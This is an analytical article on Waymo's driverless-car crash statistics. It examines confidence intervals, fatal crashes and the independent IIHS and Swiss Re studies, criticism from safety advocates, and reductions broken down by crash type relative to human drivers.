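If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, $\lambda$ would be 58, and the probability of three or fewer serious crashes would be less than one in a hundred billion billion. So luck alone can't explain the gap, but it could have made the gap look larger or smaller than it is. To find out by how much, we can try different values of $\lambda$ and see which ones would make a count of three surprising.

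| Long-run average | Chance of three or fewer | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 99.6% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 98% | 8% |
| 3 | 65% | 58% |
| 6 | 15% | 94% |
| 8.77 | 2.5% | 99% |

The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three crashes is 0.62 to 8.77. If the true average were above 8.77, three or fewer crashes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of three or more crashes if the average were below 0.62. Dividing both ends of the interval by the 58 expected crashes gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, which is a reduction of 85% to 99%.

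The 95% means that, over many uses, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value. Waymo explains it a little loosely on the hub, saying that if the error bars don't cross zero, "we are 95% confident the result is not due to chance". The interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of crashes, so it doesn't reflect any error in the human baseline, which would shift the whole range.

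Crashes are also not always independent. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reports that a single crash in Phoenix in November 2026 involved two Waymo cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries. The hub counts crashed vehicles, so this one crash could add two to the serious count. Clustering like this makes the Poisson interval too narrow.

### Ratios and miles per crash

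In its post on the September results, Waymo described the 95% reduction as "20x fewer" serious crashes, which is about right, since 58 is about 19 times three. But the interval that gives a reduction of 85% to 99% also gives a ratio of 7 to 94. The ratio is so uncertain because it divides by a very small number that luck could easily have changed. The number of avoided crashes is much less uncertain, at between 49 and 57, so "55 fewer" is a safer claim than "20x fewer".

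Miles per crash has the same weakness, which is another reason to prefer crashes per mile. Waymo's cars have driven about 90 million miles per serious crash, with an interval from 31 million to 438 million. One more serious crash would cut the 90 million by a quarter, to 68 million, which sounds alarming, but the reduction would only go from 94.8% to 93.1%. In Los Angeles, where the cars have had no serious crashes, miles per crash can't be calculated.

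### More crashes, narrower intervals

For the 80 or so crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, the 95% Poisson interval is 63 to 100. Compared with the 437 crashes expected, that is a reduction of between 77% and 85%. The standard error, as a percentage of the count, shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of crashes. It is about 58% for three crashes, 11% for 80 and 7% for 183. The 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction.

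The table adds two hypothetical cases, discussed below, in which Waymo's count of serious crashes turns out to be too low.

| Outcome | Observed | Expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| The same, with two more crashes | 5 | 58 | 91% | 80% to 97% |
| The same, with five more crashes | 8 | 58 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
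| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The any-injury result has the narrowest interval of the three, but it is not the most certain. Depending on how many human injury crashes are assumed to go unreported, the estimated reduction varies from 74% to 87%, a wider range than chance produces. For serious crashes, chance is the larger source of uncertainty. If the human baseline were 20% too high, the estimated reduction would fall only from 95% to about 94%, but chance alone could produce the 95% estimate if the true reduction were 85%.

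An interval can't make a comparison reliable without a sound baseline. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), whose interval methods Waymo still uses, counted plenty of property damage crashes in the first 7.1 million miles, but called the comparison with human drivers inconclusive because the human crash rate was too uncertain.

### If some unknown crashes turn out to be serious

Waymo still marks some crashes "unknown" because it lacks the police report, and the 95% reduction would shrink if any of them turned out to be serious. Five serious crashes among them would make it 86%, and about eight would bring it down to the 82% that Waymo reports for the other two outcomes. The conclusion that Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers is therefore robust, even though the exact percentage could change.

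A crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026 shows how this could happen. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an SUV hit the rear corner of a Waymo at high speed while the Waymo was waiting at a red light, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to a hospital with serious injuries. The count includes only one confirmed serious crash in the Phoenix area, which Scottsdale is part of, and that is very probably a fatal one from 2025, so the Scottsdale crash is presumably missing. Either the officer graded the injury below "incapacitating", or Waymo didn't have the police report in time.

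The most recent months are most likely to have such gaps because police reports take time to arrive, which is another reason not to treat the rise from 92% to 95% as a trend. Waymo has also misclassified some crashes. Waymo (2025) reports in the hub's release notes that one of its download files marked eight injury crashes as having no injury, though the published rates were correct. Eight crashes make little difference to a total of 183, but eight more would raise the count of serious crashes from three to 11.

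The next quarter of data will cover two Los Angeles crashes that may count as serious-injury crashes. On July 26, a car that had hit a pedestrian crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Waymo's report alleged that the pedestrian's injury was serious, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. In September, a speeding SUV on the wrong side of the road hit a Waymo head-on, and The Machine Record lists the SUV driver's alleged injuries as serious. If the police graded the injuries in both crashes as serious, and Waymo's cars had no other such crashes, the next release would show a reduction of 92% or 93%. An October report from Atlanta, which The Machine Record also reproduces, alleges serious injuries to two people in a speeding car that hit a stationary Waymo.

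A fall of two or three points in the headline figure, like the earlier rise, would not mean that the cars' safety had changed.

### Why the human sample hardly matters

The uncertainty in a comparison depends almost entirely on the size of the smaller group, so Waymo's few hundred million miles aren't too small a sample just because human drivers in the United States cover trillions of miles a year. Waymo illustrates this with exam results. Suppose 30% of the 1,000 students in a school district fail a test, and 10 out of 20 fail in one class. The class's higher failure rate could be luck, because 20 students are so few. Comparing the class with a whole state instead of the district would make almost no difference to that uncertainty.

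The same is true of an earlier set of Waymo's figures. Over 71.1 million miles, its cars had 34 airbag crashes, 71% fewer than the human baseline for that period. The baseline rested on 17.8 billion miles of human driving, which works out to about 29,000 crashes. The uncertainty due to chance is about 17% for a count of 34 and about half a percent for a count of 29,000. If the human sample had covered only 100 million miles, the interval for the reduction would have been about a tenth wider. Even with 10 million human miles, fewer than Waymo's cars drove, the result would have been statistically significant.

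Waymo calculates its percentage reductions with a method that accounts for chance variation in both the human and Waymo crash counts. It adds the two counts together and calculates Waymo's share of the total. If the two crash rates were equal, that share would match Waymo's share of the combined miles. It then finds the range of true shares consistent with the observed share and converts that range into a range of reductions. Because the human sample is so large, the result is nearly the same as dividing the Poisson interval by the expected count, as above.

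### When the count is zero

The hub shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but this means very little because so few crashes were expected. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's estimate, from the June 2026 release, that human drivers would have had roughly 1.2 serious crashes over the same miles. Under a Poisson distribution, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. By September the expected number had risen to about 1.9, and the probability had fallen to 15%.

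When no events have occurred, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. The probability of seeing no events is $e^{-\lambda}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about 3. So if nothing has happened in $n$ miles, the true rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. (This is a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% at one end, so it is a little lower than the upper end of the two-sided intervals above.) In Atlanta, the record is compatible with an expected count of up to three serious crashes, more than the 1.9 expected of human drivers, so it doesn't establish a reduction. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about 10, a count of zero indicates a reduction of at least 70%.

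The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety* (2016) by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a single death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, and dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles.

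More precise claims require far more driving. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, because the 95% interval for a count of 96 extends about 20% above and below it. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Researchers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet's death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers, if it really was.

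Despite these totals, we can still learn about driverless safety from miles driven. Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common than deaths, so Waymo can already report on them. The 11 billion miles also apply to a fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% lower, it would need only about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing that it beat the 2016 human rate.

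### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But their calculation applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes over those miles, both while the Waymo car was empty.

The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (30270-9724) reproduces what Waymo told NHTSA. The Waymo was stopped in traffic with a passenger car behind it. An SUV approached "at an extreme rate of speed" and hit that car, pushing it into the back of the Waymo. The Waymo began to spin, the SUV hit its side, and the Waymo's rear struck another car. At least two other vehicles were involved. A person in one of the vehicles and an animal died at the scene, and Waymo received notice of injuries to five other people.

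The second was in Tempe, Arizona, at 1:21 a.m. one night in September 2025. According to Waymo's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* 30270-11713, its car had its turn signal on and had slowed to 8 mph in the right lane to turn into a parking lot, and was yielding to a pedestrian on the sidewalk. A motorcycle hit the car's rear left corner from behind, and the rider fell into the next lane. A passing car then struck the rider and left the scene. The rider died in a hospital.

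These are the company's own accounts, and an SGO report doesn't establish fault. If they are accurate, the San Francisco car probably couldn't have avoided its crash. The Tempe case is slightly less clear because the car's slowing was part of the sequence of events, but a human driver turning into the same parking lot would have slowed too.

Waymo's count of serious crashes, which includes fatal ones, stands at three, so it could include at most one fatal crash besides the two described here. (The count excludes fatal crashes on freeways and any still marked unknown.) These two are therefore very probably among the three serious crashes behind the 95% figure. In both, another vehicle ran into the Waymo from behind.

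The figures exclude a death in Dallas on August 7, 2026, because the data ended in June and Dallas isn't one of the five areas where Waymo compares its vehicles with human drivers. *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) reports that an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the Waymo was in the opposite lane.

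Two fatal crashes are far too few to support a percentage reduction. At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about 3.3 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. This comparison is rough because the national rate counts people killed, not crashes, and includes freeways. The 95% interval for two events is 0.24 to 7.2, so the record is consistent with anything from 93% fewer deaths than human drivers to more than twice as many. Comparing two with 3.3 gives "39% fewer deaths", but publishing that figure would be misleading.

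With two fatal crashes instead of none, the three in the rule of three becomes 6.3. At the 2024 death rate, Waymo's cars would have to reach about 525 million miles without a third fatal crash to show, by this rough test, that they were safer than human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, they would reach that total in the fall of 2027, or sooner if the fleet grows as planned. Each further fatal crash would push the date back, whoever caused it.

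Waymo says it calculates in advance how much driving a comparison needs, and makes the comparison only when it would be likely to detect a real difference. This is good practice, as long as Waymo follows it whether or not the results are favorable. Waymo has already published human baselines for fatal crashes and intends to add that category to the hub. It did something similar with serious injuries, which it added to its downloadable comparisons in June 2025.

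In the meantime, the evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo points out that its cars are designed not to speed, drive drunk or get distracted, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the Waymo Driver in their place. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation depends on how well its designers modeled the road and the other drivers, so this is weaker evidence than a crash record. But it fits the two known deaths, in which the Waymo was hit.

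### One record for many software versions

The pooled record covers many software versions and a June 2025 change in NHTSA's reporting rules that ended the reporting of some minor crashes. Waymo expected the change to have no effect on its injury and airbag figures, but it dropped its comparison of property damage crashes.

Because the figures pool all software versions, a bad new release would barely change them. Suppose an update made Waymo's cars as dangerous as human drivers. In a month they would drive about 17 million miles and have about four serious crashes. That would bring the total to seven, against about 62 expected from human drivers, which is still 89% fewer. Waymo would notice much sooner than the public, because injury crashes would jump from about 11 a month to more than 60. The public would have to wait for the next quarterly release, and even then the overall reduction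 in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to about 78%.

Subtracting one release from the next gives a more current figure. Between the March and June totals, Waymo's cars had roughly 13 airbag crashes, against about 65 expected. That 80% reduction is in line with the longer record, but its interval is about 66% to 89%. These numbers are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. A quarter can also include more than one version of the software.

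Nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for a single version of Waymo's driving system. The Tempe report identifies the system in the car as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10", so outsiders can sometimes sort crashes by version, but Waymo publishes its miles by city. If it also published miles by major version, outsiders could check whether injury and airbag crashes had risen after an update, although serious crashes would still be too rare to compare.

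## Checking the result against insurers' and outside researchers' studies

Waymo chooses the outcomes, the human baseline and the adjustments behind the figures on its hub. An outside study is a more useful check the more it replaces those choices with someone else's data or judgment. IIHS did this by deciding for itself which of Waymo's crashes to count. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), worked with Waymo to count insurance claims instead of crashes.

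### The IIHS study

IIHS paid for the more independent of the two studies. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 reports, covering 977 separate incidents, that operators of automated vehicles filed under the SGO between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded about a quarter of the incidents because the car wasn't on a public road, a person was driving it, or they didn't consider the event a crash (for example, when a parking gate's arm came down on the car). This left 736 crashes.

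For each crash, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They always counted an airbag deployment but usually didn't count a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, together 22% of the total.

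Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these 159 crashes in just under 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The police-reported rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, was 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on how the researchers read the reports. The table shows what happens to it under other readings.

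| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe", as IIHS counted | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| With a more inclusive reading of the reports | about 79 | 1.6 | 61% lower |
| With every rejected crash that involved the police | about 113 | 2.3 | 44% lower |
| Every contact Waymo reported | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

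The figure of 79 comes from *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which used a language model to apply a similar test to the same kind of reports. The model classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%, and the table is based on the assumption that the extra crashes would be spread evenly among operators.

The 113 comes from a check that IIHS ran on its own judgments. The SGO reports recorded police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those the researchers rejected. Teoh and colleagues took this as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes. But 16% of the 577 crashes they rejected is 92. Across all three groups, about 180 crashes involved the police, more than the 159 they counted. Police involvement doesn't always lead to a crash report, so 113 is a pessimistic figure for Waymo. Even with that figure, Waymo's rate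 stays well below the human one. The gap would close only if the researchers were wrong about nearly half of the 308 Waymo crashes they rejected.

The study has other weaknesses. It is a preprint that IIHS has submitted to a journal. Operators had redacted parts of nearly all the crash accounts. The data end in 2024 and cover less than a fifth of the miles now on Waymo's hub. Two of the three researchers helped write the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff, and the hub carries a quotation from IIHS's chief research officer praising Waymo's openness. Such ties are common in a small field, and anyone who doubts the study can read all 736 crash reports, which are public.

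### Why IIHS found a smaller reduction

The 68% includes crashes in which nobody was hurt, while Waymo's headline figures cover crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags. Waymo's advantage is smaller in minor crashes. Its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, found a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes and an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes alone, almost the same as the 82% on the hub.

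To reach that figure, IIHS removed Waymo crashes that the police would probably never have heard about. Across all operators, it removed 31 of the 56 crashes with a minor injury. The hub instead raises the human rate to allow for unreported injuries. The injury rates per million miles are 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers in the IIHS study, and 0.67 and 3.77 on the hub. Both rates are about two and a half times as high on the hub, so the percentage difference between them barely changes. This is good evidence that the 82% doesn't depend on the underreporting adjustment, which was the weakest part of Waymo's calculation.

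The IIHS injury figure is somewhat uncertain, though, because it is based on 14 injury crashes and excludes seven of unknown severity. If all seven injured someone, the reduction would be 72%.

IIHS also used a cruder human baseline, which probably understates Waymo's advantage. It compared Waymo with drivers across whole urban areas, without weighting for the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars go. The effect is largest in San Francisco, where the federal traffic data include Oakland and other surrounding places. IIHS found that Waymo's rate there, 1.56 crashes per million miles, was only 35% lower than the human rate of 2.40. Waymo's rate is 73% lower than the human rate Chen and colleagues give for the city (5.86), and 81% lower than their rate weighted for location (8.08).

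In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was about 3% higher than the rate for human drivers, but Waymo's rate was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Headlines about either city would be misleading without that background.

### Counting insurance claims

Operators write their own crash reports, and rereading the reports can't fix that weakness. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* describes 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party. Working from the operators' written accounts, the language model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, journalists reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and judged that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them. They may well be right, but they too relied mostly on Waymo's account.

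A third-party liability claim is a demand for payment by someone who holds a driver responsible for injuring them or damaging their property. If a speeding SUV hits a Waymo at a red light, Waymo's crash count goes up by one, but the SUV driver's insurer would normally pay and Waymo would face no claim. Claims therefore measure the harm a driver is responsible for better than crash counts do. They also include scrapes that nobody reports to the police. But a claim isn't a finding of fault. Some claims fail, and insurers sometimes pay small ones because disputing them would cost more.

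Swiss Re led two studies of this kind with Waymo. The earlier one, published in the journal *Heliyon* in 2024, covered 3.8 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, it found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. Human drivers would have had about four injury claims over that distance, judging by the rates in the later study. By the rule of three, zero claims was therefore only weak evidence of a reduction.

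The later study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than expected for human drivers. These percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

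The study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The expected numbers of claims fall to about 64 for property damage and 20 for injury, so these drivers had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general.

The next table compares these results with the hub's. The intervals for the claims use the Poisson method from the previous section and do not account for any error in the human rates.

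| Study and outcome | Miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, police-reportable crashes | 50.0 million | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| IIHS, injury crashes | 50.0 million | 14 | 74 | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Swiss Re, property-damage claims | 25.3 million | 9 | 75 | 88% | 77% to 95% |
| Swiss Re, injury claims | 25.3 million | 2 | 25 | 92% | 71% to 99% |
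| Waymo's hub, injury crashes | 271.3 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The hub's miles include the miles in the other studies, so the table shows much the same driving measured in different ways. We can't tell from it whether Waymo has kept up its record since 2024.

The claims study is less independent than the IIHS one because Waymo took part in it. The hub still lists it as under peer review, although Quartz (2026) reported in July that the research, including the Swiss Re collaboration, had passed peer review. Only the 3.8-million-mile study has. Claims data also have biases. People may be quicker to claim against a rich company than against another motorist, which would make Waymo look worse. Waymo might settle some minor damage without a formal claim, which would make it look better. Injury claims can take months or years to arrive, so a recent record may look better than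 it is unless the researchers allow for the delay.

The human baseline for the claims is matched by zip code. Motor insurers usually set prices by where a customer lives, which, as Jang points out, is a poor guide to where a robotaxi drives. If the human claims are assigned to zip codes by home address, this match is less precise than the hub's, which uses half-square-mile cells.

Jang also works through what an insurer should charge when Waymo moves somewhere new. Insurers combine a customer's own record with a group average, and give the record more weight as it grows. In simplified form, for crash rates, the calculation is

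$$\log \lambda_{\text{estimate}} = Z \log \lambda_{\text{city}} + (1-Z)\log \lambda_{\text{average}}$$

where $Z$, the credibility weight, runs from 0 for a city with no record to nearly 1 for a city with a very long one. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, Jang found weights of only 0.12 to 0.46 for the four cities. Suppose Waymo's average is 6 crashes per million miles and one city's record shows 3. With a weight of 0.46, the insurer would expect 4.4, and with a weight of 0.12 it would expect 5.5. In a city where Waymo has never driven, the weight is zero and the estimate comes entirely from elsewhere. An insurer pricing Waymo in Miami or Boston on the strength of Phoenix would be making an assumption that none of these studies tested.

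### An early comparison with Uber drivers

In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared San Francisco crash rates for Uber drivers, automated cars with a human supervisor, driverless Waymos and driverless Cruises. They were trying to compare driverless cars with people who drive passengers for a living, a comparison for which Waymo says public data is lacking. Unlike later studies, theirs had the advantages of comparing groups in the same city and covering a second driverless company.

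The study's main limitation is now its age. Waymo's cars had driven only about 2.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco by the end of 2023, a distance over which human drivers would have had about one serious crash. The study could therefore test only minor crashes, where companies and people differ most in what they report. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, so the Cruise half of the comparison describes a service that no longer exists.

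### What the critics say

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American lobbying group, set out its objections in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reported them a month later, along with Waymo's replies. The group found that 45% of Waymo's reported crashes involved a Waymo car with no passengers. Cathy Chase, its president, argued that empty cars lower the injury rate "by default" and that the lower rate may have nothing to do with how well the car drives.

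The IIHS data allow a rougher but more direct test of this than the airbag figures that Waymo cites in reply. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car, and six of those 31 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome. For cars with passengers, the figure was 15 of 33. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, Waymo would have had about 40% more injury crashes, and the reduction would have fallen from 81% to about 74%. Counting every unknown outcome as an injury as well would bring it to about 61%. Chase is right that empty cars flatter the figure, but they explain a small part of it. (A car with a passenger may also take different routes at different times, so the two groups aren't perfectly matched.)

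Chase's letter adds that it is "incongruous" to claim a safety benefit from crashes with nobody aboard when the purpose of the cars is to carry people. This is a good objection because it concerns the use of miles as the unit. For a city, the relevant measure is injuries for a given amount of passenger travel, which miles driven empty don't provide.

Streetsblog NYC (2026), a news site that campaigns for safer streets, makes a related complaint that the data don't show citywide benefits. Such benefits would be hard to detect yet because Waymo accounts for so little driving. In 2024, it drove 13.5 million driverless miles around San Francisco, while human drivers covered about 10.5 billion miles on the area's surface streets. Even if Waymo's cars had never crashed, they would have cut the area's crashes by only about 0.13%.

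In the long run, the effect on a city's injury crashes depends on how much human driving the service replaces. At 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, 100 Waymo miles result in about as many of these crashes as 18 human-driven miles. If nearly half of Waymo's miles are empty, roughly a third of the miles with passengers would have to replace human driving for the city to have fewer injury crashes. That seems likely where riders would otherwise take an Uber or drive their own cars, and much less certain where they would have walked or taken a train. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This is the wrong test, because a Waymo trip that replaces no driving adds some risk, however little traffic it adds.

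The advocates also say that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, against about 30% for human drivers nationally. Teoh and colleagues classed 19 of the 64 crashes that matter most as front-to-rear, or 30%, which is almost the same as the human share in the same areas. The advocates' figure is probably higher because the SGO data include many light contacts. In any case, a large share of one type of crash can mean that the other types have become rare.

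Shaun Kildare, the group's research director, called Waymo's mileage "a drop in the bucket" compared with what Americans drive in a year. That is a fair objection for deaths but not for injuries, because Waymo's cars have had enough injuries to compare. Kildare made a stronger point about Waymo cars that had driven past school buses and onto light rail tracks, saying that a driver trained at a cost of billions "should be better than the worst of our drivers."

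None of the outside studies can resolve that criticism. Hawkins describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Incidents like this, or like illegally passing a school bus, rarely show up in crash data. The delay might lead to a liability claim, but only if someone could show that it caused harm. The IIHS and Swiss Re studies give good reason to believe Waymo's crash figures, but like the hub, they miss dangerous driving that ends without a crash.

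*Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarizes a 2024 academic study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who matched 2,100 crashes of automated and partly automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. Accidents were less likely for the automated vehicles in most conditions, but 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent when turning. These two figures deserve attention because they come from outside the industry and are unfavorable to it. They are weak evidence about Waymo, however, because the sample covers several companies and mixes driverless cars with ordinary cars that have driver-assistance features. Waymo's hub does not break down mileage by time of day, so it cannot be used to test the dawn and dusk figure.

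Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the average human driver doesn't make a service "safe", but they defend the average as a baseline because it is quick to calculate and easy to understand. This seems right for regular monitoring. Because the IIHS result uses that baseline, though, it can't settle whether Waymo should be held to the standard of a careful, sober driver.

### Mileage that only Waymo publishes

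IIHS chose its own crashes and its own human baseline, but it relied on Waymo's mileage figures, as the insurance studies did. An error in those figures would bias every result in the same direction, so agreement among the studies would not reveal it. To erase the 68% reduction, though, the error would have to be so large that Waymo's cars had driven only about 16 million miles in the period rather than 50 million.

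For other companies, researchers have crash counts but not the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including some with a human supervisor on board. If Zoox's cars had driven 5 million miles, 10 crashes would be 2 per million, about half the human rate. If they had driven 1 million miles, the rate would be 10 per million, more than twice the human rate.

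The reports can show what kinds of crashes each company had. The researchers judged 35% of Cruise's reported incidents serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Among police-reportable crashes with no driver aboard, they thought Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% and Waymo's in 16%. These differences may reflect how the two systems drove, or Cruise's concentration in San Francisco, where 32 of its 41 driverless crashes happened. They don't establish that Cruise crashed more often.

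Companies record driverless crashes differently in the SGO data. In the field for the type of driver, Waymo enters "None", while Cruise entered a remote operator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that a search for "None" in the 2021–2024 data returned 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined. A researcher who didn't know about the difference in recording would think that almost no other company had run driverless cars.

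Teoh and colleagues propose that NHTSA require every operator to report its miles by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion." Until that changes, a company that publishes no mileage avoids the scrutiny Waymo has accepted, and the absence of a bad crash rate for its cars doesn't show that they are safe.

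## Breaking the average down by crash type, place and road

The outside studies support the 82% reduction in injury crashes, but that figure averages very different results. Waymo sorts each crash into one of 11 types. The table covers the 271.3 million miles through June 2026, and its intervals account only for chance variation.

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
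|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% | 90% to nearly 100% |
| Lateral (such as sideswipes) | 12 | 68 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Secondary (another collision comes first) | 23 | 55 | 59% | 37% to 73% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
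| All others | 3 | 20 | 85% | 56% to 97% |

The rows add up to 167 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. Head-on collisions probably account for most of the other 16, against about 35 expected.

Waymo estimates that it avoided 841 injury crashes, 389 of them at intersections. A collision between two vehicles at an intersection usually starts with one driver's mistake, such as running a red light. If Waymo's cars had avoided only their own mistakes, their intersection crashes would have fallen by roughly half. A 96% reduction means they also avoid most of the crashes that other drivers start.

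The evidence of a benefit looks weaker for head-on collisions. Waymo's cars had nine that set off an airbag, against 13 expected for human drivers. The difference isn't statistically significant, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have nine or fewer about one time in six. The confidence interval runs from 68% fewer of these collisions than human drivers to 31% more.

Splitting a record this way always leaves some types with too few crashes to judge, though more miles gradually fix that. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo applied the 11 types to the first 56.7 million miles, through January 2025. They found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and 91% fewer airbag crashes there. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists were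 also significantly less frequent, as were single-vehicle and secondary injury crashes. Front-to-rear and lateral crashes did not show a significant reduction in that study, but both reductions are now clear with nearly five times the mileage. The study found no type in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers. That is reassuring for the common types, but a real increase in a rare type could have gone undetected.

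### Why front-to-rear crashes fall least

Human drivers as a group rear-end other cars as often as they are rear-ended, so the 169 expected front-to-rear crashes split into about 85 of each. If a driverless fleet never ran into anyone, but other drivers ran into it as often as they run into each other, its front-to-rear crashes would fall by half, close to the 48% drop in Waymo's.

Data on who hit whom support this explanation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used the points of contact that operators recorded in rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. In the version of the analysis that covers almost only Waymo's cars, they ran into the back of another vehicle about 11 times (interval 2 to 23) for every 100 times that someone ran into them. Applied to the 88 injury crashes, that ratio puts the Waymo behind in about nine and in front in 79. Waymo's cars would therefore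 run into the vehicle ahead 89% less often than human drivers do, but would be hit from behind only 7% less often than human drivers are. This split is rough because the ratio comes from crashes in 2021 to 2024.

The pattern predates Waymo's taxi service. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò and colleagues, 2017) analyzed accidents that five companies reported while testing cars on public roads between 2014 and early 2017. Most often, a conventional car hit the automated one from behind, which happened about twice as often as rear-end collisions do among conventional cars. In 60% of the accidents, the vehicles' relative speed was below 10 mph.

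Automated cars might contribute to these crashes by braking abruptly or stopping where nobody expects it. A Waymo that brakes hard for a shadow could be hit from behind, just as a human driver could. Waymo's count includes every crash in which someone hits its stopped car, so the 48% already reflects any harm of this kind, but we can't tell from it how much there is.

The injury figures can't settle the question because they are biased in two opposite directions. Without the 32% allowance for unreported human injuries, the number of front-to-rear injury crashes expected of human drivers falls from 169 to 115. Other drivers would then have hit Waymo's cars from behind about 37% more often than they hit each other. On the other hand, the injury figures miss some collisions because Waymo's cars are sometimes empty. Among the 167 more serious driverless crashes that *Where ADS Crashes Differ*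 compared, someone was injured in 44% of those with a passenger aboard and 14% of those without.

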